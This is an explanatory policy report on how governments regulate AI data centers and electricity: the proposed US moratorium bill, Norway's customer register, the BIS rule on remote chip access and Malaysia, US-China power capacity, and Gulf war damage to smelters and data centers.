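The most direct attempt to limit AI by limiting data centers is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced the House version on June 24. The bill's stated purpose is to protect the public from AI, whereas New York's moratorium and the November ballot measures were mainly about cost and local impact.

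The Senate text, US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center, including projects already under construction. It defines an AI data center as either a site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," whatever its size, or a site that:

- can draw more than 20 MW; and
- can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack, or cools its hardware with liquid.

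By the conversion used for other power thresholds, a 20 MW site could do about 3 to 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is above the EU's threshold for safety evaluations and below California's threshold.

The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that met three conditions and one of those laws expressly ended it. First, the federal government would have to review AI products for safety before their release. Second, the laws would have to prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. Third, new data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would need union labor and the consent of affected communities. Congress could therefore pass a strict AI testing law and still leave the moratorium in place.

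The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing equipment for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. Since the ban would start on the day of enactment, before the United States had such laws itself, few if any countries would be exempt.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its electricity and water use, noise, finances and wages. It could also inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Operators would not have to report their chips or training runs, the information an AI regulator would need most.

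### Could a construction halt make AI safer?

The sponsors argue that AI is advancing faster than Congress can respond and that a halt would "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It also notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too. The export ban is meant to address that condition by keeping the race from moving abroad.

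A halt would also give AI companies a reason to accept a safety law, because they could not expand until one passed. It could bring together people with different objections to AI, from neighbors of data centers to labor unions, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

By current estimates, the largest site's power capacity grows about 2.3-fold a year, computing per watt 1.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together raise its effective computing about elevenfold a year. If construction and upgrades stopped, only the algorithms would keep improving, and the same elevenfold gain would take about 2.2 years instead of one. If companies could still replace old chips, it would take about 1.5 years. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on what counts as "upgrading," which the bill does not define.

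This rough estimate suggests that a halt would delay AI progress considerably without stopping it. The delay could be longer if the halt also slowed the search for better algorithms, which requires computing, or shorter if companies moved chips from answering users' requests to training.

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge doubts that even this delay would help. Her Asterisk article *Pausing isn't policy* argues that limits on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because the weapons need rare materials, whereas data centers need mostly ordinary inputs such as land, electricity and cooling. She expects developers to build in friendlier countries, as they did when Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022. The export ban would make moving harder because developers abroad would struggle to replace American chips, but China could keep building with its own. Purser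 also objects that the ban would use up American bargaining power by pressing labor and environmental conditions on other countries, when Washington could use it to negotiate on AI safety.

She also objects that the definition would cover many ordinary cloud and business data centers, although AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center work in 2025. She argues that Congress could address the dangers of AI more directly by giving a safety institute the power to test leading models. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and possible presidential candidate, raised a related problem in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026): "A pause is fine — but then what?"

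Other critics reject the goal as well as the method. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" and expects a construction ban to crash the AI market. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, disputes the sponsors' assumption that only technology company owners gain from data centers. It argues that customers gain too, because they value AI services at more than the price they pay.

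The strongest objection is that, if the aim is safer AI, a law requiring tests of leading models would be a better substitute because it would address the danger directly without holding up a bank's computers. The sponsors could answer that Congress has not passed such a law and may never do so without pressure. The case for the halt therefore depends largely on whether it would lead to a safety law, and its long list of unrelated conditions makes that less likely.

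### What became of the bill

Neither version got past committee. The legislative tracker LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral on the day Sanders introduced it. The House bill had nine cosponsors, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House announcement lists "long-term economic and social stability" among the things to protect, where the Senate announcement had "the future of humanity".

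Political support for a national data center moratorium grew during the year. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, a group of current and incoming House members held a press conference to demand its passage. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, spoke of "alarm bells" about AI, while Chellie Pingree of Maine emphasized energy costs and pollution, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that his earlier data center bill dealt with household electricity bills, and that the economist Matt Hasan warned that a coalition that wants accountability is not necessarily prepared to stop construction nationwide.

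The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass one first. The sponsors could reintroduce them in a more supportive Congress, but President Trump, whose administration promotes data centers, could veto them. Sanders has also sought limits on AI itself. In a Senate speech reported in early December, he called for laws to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

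### Norway's register of data centers

Norway requires operators to register data centers above 500 kW with Nkom, its communications regulator. The American bill's threshold is 20 MW. A 500 kW site could run about 300 H100s, and satellites would probably miss it.

Since July 1, 2026, operators have also had to keep up-to-date records of their customers, including names, contact details and the location of their equipment. Nkom, the National Security Authority, the police security service, the police and prosecutors can each demand information about particular customers under certain conditions, mainly to protect national security or to prevent and investigate crime. Every operator needs a representative in Norway with the authority and knowledge to answer, and must meet deadlines even outside business hours. The register must name the owner of the building. Operators that break the new rules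 intentionally or through negligence can be fined, according to CMS, which expects the cost to the industry to be small.

These rules apply to all data centers, not just those used for AI. Authorities can find out who rents space at a site, but operators do not have to report how many AI chips a customer has or what it trains on them. A customer might also resell computing time to someone whose name is not in the operator's records. Still, the register gives Norway a list of sites and a contact at each one, which it would need for any later rule on AI training. There is no evidence yet of how often authorities use the duty, because it is too new.

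Norway has also considered using land planning to ban one kind of computing. Its 2025 data center strategy distinguished sites that support digital services from those used for cryptocurrency, and the government said it would assess a temporary or permanent ban on new data centers that mainly mine cryptocurrency, according to CMS's *What is new in the Norwegian data centre sector?* (2025). Such a ban would show whether officials can enforce a rule about what a data center's computers do, rather than how much power they use.

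### Location, supplier and amount

The cases differ in how directly they target AI and in what they have changed:

| Case | Was AI the target? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| US moratorium bill, 2026 | Yes, including its safety risks | None, because it has not passed |
| China's half-price power, reported 2025 | Yes, but to replace foreign chips | Lower running costs for Chinese chips |
| China's efficiency standard, 2025 | Partly; an energy rule that excluded an AI chip | Unclear; a ban followed within six months |
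| Inner Mongolia's location policy, 2024 | Partly; extra support for large AI sites | Rapid growth around Hohhot, with several causes |
| Norway's register and disclosure duty | No; all data centers above the threshold | More information about customers |
| Singapore's pause, 2019 to 2022 | No; energy and land use | Continued construction in nearby countries |

So far, governments have had more success changing where computing takes place, or whose chips it uses, than reducing the amount of it, partly because most of these governments want more. Denmark's ranking and Britain's AI growth zones influence location. Inner Mongolia rewards AI sites for being large, and China's chip rules are meant to build up a domestic industry. Only the American bill set out to hold back AI computing as a whole.

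Another reason is that a developer refused in one place can often build in another. Understanding AI reports that one developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north. Still, the news site Heatmap counted more than 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local protests, and found that 40% of projects that met opposition were canceled. But because developers often submit several requests for one data center, a canceled project may not mean less computing.

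Singapore's pause is the only completed national one among these cases, and it is imperfect evidence of whether a pause moves construction abroad. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, but they might have built there anyway, since those countries have large markets and more land than Singapore. To measure the pause's effect, researchers would have to estimate how much the companies would have built in Singapore without it.

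## What frictions between countries does the competition for power create?

Sending large amounts of electricity across an ocean is impractical, but companies can ship what they make with it. An AI company that cannot get power in Virginia or Frankfurt can train its models in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi, and a country that closes its smelters can import the metal. Both choices free power at home but make the country depend on foreign governments and on shipping routes that a war can close.

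### China builds power plants much faster

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, 80% of it solar and wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). *China adds power 7x more than the US in 2025* reports that the U.S. Energy Information Administration projected about 63 GW for the United States. China added roughly seven to nine times as much, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the U.S. figure leaves out small systems such as rooftop panels.

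China's total power generation capacity passed 4,000 GW in 2026, about 1.7 times that of the United States and the European Union combined (Aris, 2026, *China becomes first country to pass 4TW of power generation capacity*). China took eight years to go from 1,000 to 2,000 GW and less than two years to add the latest 1,000 GW.

China consumed 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). Zheng's *China records historic green power shift* (2026) reports that this is more than double American consumption. Chinese consumption grew by 5% that year, or about 490 TWh, roughly equal to the 485 TWh that all the world's data centers used.

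Total capacity overstates how much power a country with many solar panels can reliably supply, because the panels produce nothing at night. The reserve margin, the amount by which dependable capacity exceeds peak demand, is a better measure of spare capacity. David Fishman, a consultant on China's power sector, told *Fortune* in August 2025 that the national margin had never fallen below 80 to 100%, while American grids typically run at about 15%. Local shortages can still occur when the national margin is high. In August 2022 a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan, and the province ordered factories to close.

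Electricity prices are harder to compare. American industry paid an average of just under $90 per MWh in 2025. Chinese prices vary by province, and some local governments halve the electricity bills of data centers that use Chinese chips. Any price gap matters much more to smelters than to AI companies, which spend only a small share of their revenue on electricity. Cheap power helps explain why China makes more than half of the world's aluminum, but it is a much weaker explanation for success in AI.

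### The argument for faster permits

American companies and officials often cite China's growth in power capacity to argue for faster construction at home. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House that China had added 429 GW in 2024, while the United States had added only 51 GW. It called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the government to aim for 100 GW of new capacity a year, partly through faster permitting.

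Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House energy committee, called China's nuclear growth "impressive" at a hearing in June 2026. According to the American Nuclear Society's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026), he added that the United States had once built 80 GW of nuclear power in 14 years. Chinese builders took an average of six years to finish a reactor between 2012 and 2021, compared with nine worldwide. But nuclear power is a small part of China's lead. It made up 1.1 GW, or 0.2%, of the generating capacity China added in 2025, according to the EIA's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016*.

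Morgan Bazilian, who directs an energy policy institute at the Colorado School of Mines, and Jahara Matisek, an Air Force officer, make a military version of the argument in *The Grid is the Arsenal*. They write that China has built more than 30,000 km of very high-voltage lines to carry power from its interior to its coastal factories. They want the Pentagon to be able to name manufacturing hubs as "Defense Energy Security Zones," which would get faster federal permits. This would help arms factories more directly than faster permits for all projects, which would also help data centers.

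Permits explain only part of the difference. China got most of its new capacity from solar and wind, while the Trump administration has made large solar and wind projects harder to build, as Canary Media points out. Faster approval for gas plants would not shorten the six-to-seven-year wait for a large turbine.

### China has the power but lacks the chips

The main objection to the "electron gap" argument is that Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips, not electricity. Trivium China makes this point about Huawei.

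A rough calculation supports the objection. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has about 20.2 million leading AI chips. If each drew about 1.7 kW, as an Nvidia H100 does with its share of the server and cooling, together they would need 34 GW. China added 16 times that much generating capacity in 2025. Even if the new plants averaged only a fifth of their rated output, they could power all of these chips three times over.

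Chinese companies' behavior is also consistent with this, since they have rented American chips abroad despite abundant power at home. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these rented chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), from The Business Times.

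In the United States, by contrast, companies can buy the chips, but SemiAnalysis expects their demand for power to outgrow what the grid can add. More generation would therefore help American AI companies in the near term. China's lead in power has not let its companies overtake American ones, but it will probably matter much more if and when Chinese factories can make enough good chips.

### Where AI projects go for power

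Waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in London, Frankfurt and Amsterdam give data center developers one clear reason to build farther north. Computer Weekly describes a 550 MW AI project in the Nordic region as part of a shift away from Europe's traditional data center hubs. Developers also look abroad for land, lower taxes and nearby customers, so it is hard to say how many projects moved because of power alone.

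Malaysia's data center industry has grown fastest of the documented cases. The government approved 1.25 billion ringgit of data center investment in 2021 and 95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Many of the sites are in Johor, next to Singapore, which had earlier paused new data centers.

Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November. That exceeds Peninsular Malaysia's recent peak demand of roughly 20 GW. Teoh puts the industry's capacity at 1.4 GW, about 6% of the maximum, so most of that demand is still only planned.

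The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Emirati government wanted a steady supply of American chips, and in return it promised to fund data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Emirates Global Aluminium, which is owned by Emirati sovereign wealth funds, is seeking more than a gigawatt in Oklahoma for a smelter. If both projects go ahead, each country will use the other's power, the United States for computing and the UAE for making aluminum.

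Host governments ask for different things. Norway wants to know who the data centers' customers are and plans to license sites it considers useful to society. Malaysia wants investment and has attached fewer conditions. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but it does not require operators to disclose their end users. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal control over AI, such as jurisdiction over data, from the practical ability to run the infrastructure. A host like Malaysia controls the electricity and the buildings but not the supply of chips, which the United States controls.

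### The American rule on overseas data centers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

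A new rule closed much of that gap on November 19, 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as stopping companies from getting around chip controls through data centers in third countries. Details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

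- Anyone who exports or transfers the chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Shipping the chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license as well. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
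- Data centers that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across linked sites. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 16,000 units, so 750 H100s reach the limit. With cooling, they would draw about 1.3 MW.

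A site that size is too small for satellites to find reliably and far below the 20 MW threshold in the American moratorium bill. BIS can set such a low limit because it relies on what chip sellers and data center operators know about their customers, not on how much electricity a site uses.

The rule also covers sites in Norway. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, so a supplier might need a license to install advanced chips for TikTok at Hamar. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, so some of that work may not need a license.

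### What the rule means for Malaysia

Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of computing serves the Chinese market. On that estimate, some 700 MW depends on customers the rule targets. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business.

Malaysia's data center industry ran into trouble before the rule took effect. In early November, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with an officer of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over the alleged diversion of chips to China. Shares in YTL Power, whose data center business rents space to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, fell by an eighth within days. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had stopped work on about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers and expected delays of up to six months.

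On November 24 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, three of them listed under Malaysia. *The New York Times* reported that one, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Malaysia's government told data centers not to host or serve any of the seven. Johari had already told operators to follow the American rule (*Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, AsiaOne, 2026). His ministry is also considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and the chips they use (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, AsiaOne, 2026). Pressure over chips may therefore give Malaysia the kind of oversight that Norway adopted for its own security.

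The rule could also leave booked electricity unused. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian data center project says operators may have signed for large amounts of grid power in advance, half of it for Chinese clients, and accepted the risk of a penalty for unused power because the likely profit was larger. He thinks up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen."

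That is one unnamed person's guess. If it held for all of Malaysia's 23.5 GW, almost 12 GW would be affected, though some of that would probably never have been built. Factories in Johor would benefit only if the grid company took the capacity back, because nobody else could use it while operators kept paying penalties to hold their reservations.

Some operators will suffer little. Industry sources told Mustaffa that those running ordinary cloud services for online shops and social media depend less on restricted chips. American companies, the largest foreign investors in Malaysia in 2026, may gain, since they can import chips without a license and could take over power that Chinese customers give up. China is one of the next largest investors, so Malaysia's government risks offending China if it enforces the rule and losing American chips if it doesn't.

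### Foreign owners on scarce grids

When a country ranks electricity users, it can favor some countries' companies over others even if the law does not mention nationality. Denmark is the clearest case. In June 2026 its new climate and energy minister, Samira Nawa, blamed "foreign datacentres" for the grid shortage, especially those of "American tech giants," and said they were not welcome. The governing Social Democrats contrasted these data centres with transport, industry and home heating.

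Denmark's emergency law ranks data centers by type and usefulness, so a Danish-owned site for ordinary commercial work would also be last in line for grid power. But the law mostly affects American companies, because they own almost all of Denmark's current data center capacity, Computer Weekly reports. The same government promised "massive investment" in AI for public services, which will need computing capacity in Denmark or abroad.

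A company or government that objected could use trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a rule can be discriminatory if it favors domestic suppliers in competition, even if it formally treats all suppliers the same. Denmark could answer that its ranking protects a scarce resource and also places foreign-owned factories ahead of data centers. The possible priority for data centers that help Danish companies compete would be harder to defend, because it would judge data centers by how much they benefit domestic business.

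The Trump administration could also respond in other ways. In August 2025 the president threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considers unfair to American technology companies. Whether he would respond the same way to decisions about grid queues is speculation.

Other disputes in the European Union have been similar. In the Netherlands, Meta planned a data center at Zeewolde that would have used about 1.4 TWh a year. It abandoned the plan in 2022 after local and national opposition grew, partly over giving so much renewable power to one foreign company. The Dutch government then restricted new hyperscale sites to a few areas. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centers, many American-owned, used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. Ireland has responded mainly by setting conditions on new connections.

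Such conditions create less friction than rankings because any owner can meet them. The European Commission has recommended stricter connection terms, and in June 2026 the European data center industry and 13 associations of grid operators and electricity suppliers backed the Commission's plan to make data centers adjust their demand to the grid. An American company could accept such a rule without a dispute over its nationality.

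### War in the Gulf reaches the smelters

Countries that stopped smelting aluminum because power was expensive now buy the metal from places where power is cheap, including the Gulf. About a fifth of U.S. imports of primary and alloyed aluminum come from the Gulf.

That supply route failed within weeks of the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran in late February 2026. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and most Gulf producers, which make about 9% of the world's aluminum, could not ship normally, according to Zawya's *Bahrain's Alba assesses damage after Iran strikes aluminium plants*. They also could not import enough raw material. S&P Global's *Attacks in the Middle East hit Gulf aluminum, steel plants amid war* (2026) reports that the Middle East's alumina imports in March were 63% lower than a year earlier. By mid-March, before it was attacked, Aluminium Bahrain (Alba)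 had shut down 19% of its capacity, according to Arab News' *Bahrain's aluminum producer Alba shuts down 3 smelting lines* (2026).

On March 27, air raids that Iran attributed to the United States and Israel hit two Iranian steelmakers. The next day, Iran struck Alba and EGA's main smelter, Al Taweelah in Abu Dhabi. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that both sites had links to the American military (Aris, 2026, *Iranian strikes on Gulf aluminium plants raise supply concerns*).

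A smelter has to keep its metal molten, and a long power outage can ruin the equipment. At Al Taweelah, metal solidified inside the smelting circuits, according to an unnamed person cited in *Top Gulf aluminum producer EGA halted output after Iran strike*. Ewa Manthey, a commodities strategist at the bank ING, estimated that the halt there and cuts in Bahrain and Qatar would take about 3 million tonnes of yearly capacity offline, close to half of the Middle East's production.

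EGA first said a full repair of its Al Taweelah smelter could take up to 12 months, according to Argus. The work is roughly on schedule. EGA restarted the first production line on December 1, with restoration 75% complete, and expects full output in the first quarter of 2027 (Jain, 2026, *EGA restarts first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%*).

### Why the metal did not run out

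Manthey warned in March that years of smelter closures had left Europe and the United States the most exposed buyers (The National's *Aluminium prices to remain high after Iranian attacks* (2026)). The physical loss was about as large as she feared, but the price shock lasted only a few months. The London aluminium price peaked in early June at $3,787.50 a tonne, about 19% above its prewar level, and fell back to that level, about $3,170, by late July (Home's *War?* (2026)).

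Gulf production had hardly recovered by then. In August it ran at 3.5 million tonnes a year, 2.6 million below its prewar level, according to an October column by Home summarized in the Russian trade journal Metallurgical Bulletin's *Энди Хоум* (2026). Covert shipments of Gulf metal through the strait and higher sales by smelters in China and Indonesia filled the gap, as The Business Times' *Aluminium’s war shock blunted by dark transits and Chinese supply* (2026) reports.

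China's exports of aluminum alloys doubled to 349,000 tonnes in the first eight months of 2026. The increase, equivalent to about 260,000 tonnes a year, covers only a tenth of the missing Gulf output, so other Chinese products, Indonesian metal and stocks must have covered much of the rest. In August the stocks in the London exchange's warehouses were at their lowest since 1990, according to الاقتصادية's *سعر الألمنيوم يهبط من قمة 7 أسابيع مع انحسار مخاوف المعروض* (2026). Less stock would therefore be available to offset a second supply shock.

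The war supports both sides of the argument about domestic smelting. Importers got their metal and the price soon returned to normal, which suggests that a world market protects a country better than a few subsidized plants would. But some of the replacement metal came from China, which the United States would be fighting in the CSIS war scenario. Chinese metal and much of the region's shipping would then be unavailable.

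Relying on Indonesia for metals also has drawbacks. Its coal power capacity grew by 7% to 61 GW in 2025, and companies built a quarter of the addition, about 1 GW, to serve nickel and aluminum processing, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10-year global high in 2025*. Countries that import these metals still depend on that coal power, even though the coal is burned in Indonesia.

In August the Australian government gave the owners of Tomago, the country's largest aluminium smelter, a rescue package worth 2.5 billion Australian dollars ($1.8 billion) to keep its production in the country. Tomago can make 590,000 tonnes a year, which takes about 8.3 TWh at 14 MWh per tonne. If the money kept it open for ten years, the subsidy would come to about $22 per MWh.

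The aluminium market may stay tight after the Gulf recovers. Times of Oman's *Aluminium supply shortage likely to persist through 2028 despite new capacity additions* (2026) reports a forecast that demand will exceed supply by about 400,000 tonnes in both 2027 and 2028. The Oklahoma smelter could cover such a gap, but its owners don't expect it to produce any metal before the end of the decade.

### Attacks on Gulf data centers

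Iran's attacks hit data centers before they hit the smelters. At the start of March, drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, Amazon confirmed in a statement reported in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to the equipment, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that customers of banks and payment services lost access.

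Analysts told Kahn that the attacks are a sign of a new kind of war, as AI becomes more important to strategy. So far the evidence is three sites in one conflict, and those sites ran general cloud services as well as AI.

A data center's customers can limit the damage by keeping copies of their data and software in another region, but a smelter's customers cannot copy a production line. Copies help less with training a large model, because training needs thousands of scarce chips and there may be no spare ones elsewhere. The model by Qu and colleagues, which favors the Arabian Peninsula for new data centers, leaves out the risk of attack. Companies that move there for power now have to pay for air defense, insurance or spare capacity in another country, which reduces their savings from cheap electricity.
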